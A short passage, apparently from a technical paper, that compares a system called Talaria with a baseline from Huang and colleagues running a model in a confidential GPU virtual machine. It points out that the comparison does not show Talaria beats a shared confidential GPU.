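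Huang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since their baseline runs the whole model in a protected virtual machine with GPU support. But the baseline gives each client a separate copy of the model, which slows it down. The H100 tests avoided this duplication by sending all requests to one copy. Talaria was faster than the separate copies, but this does not show that it would be faster than a shared confidential GPU.
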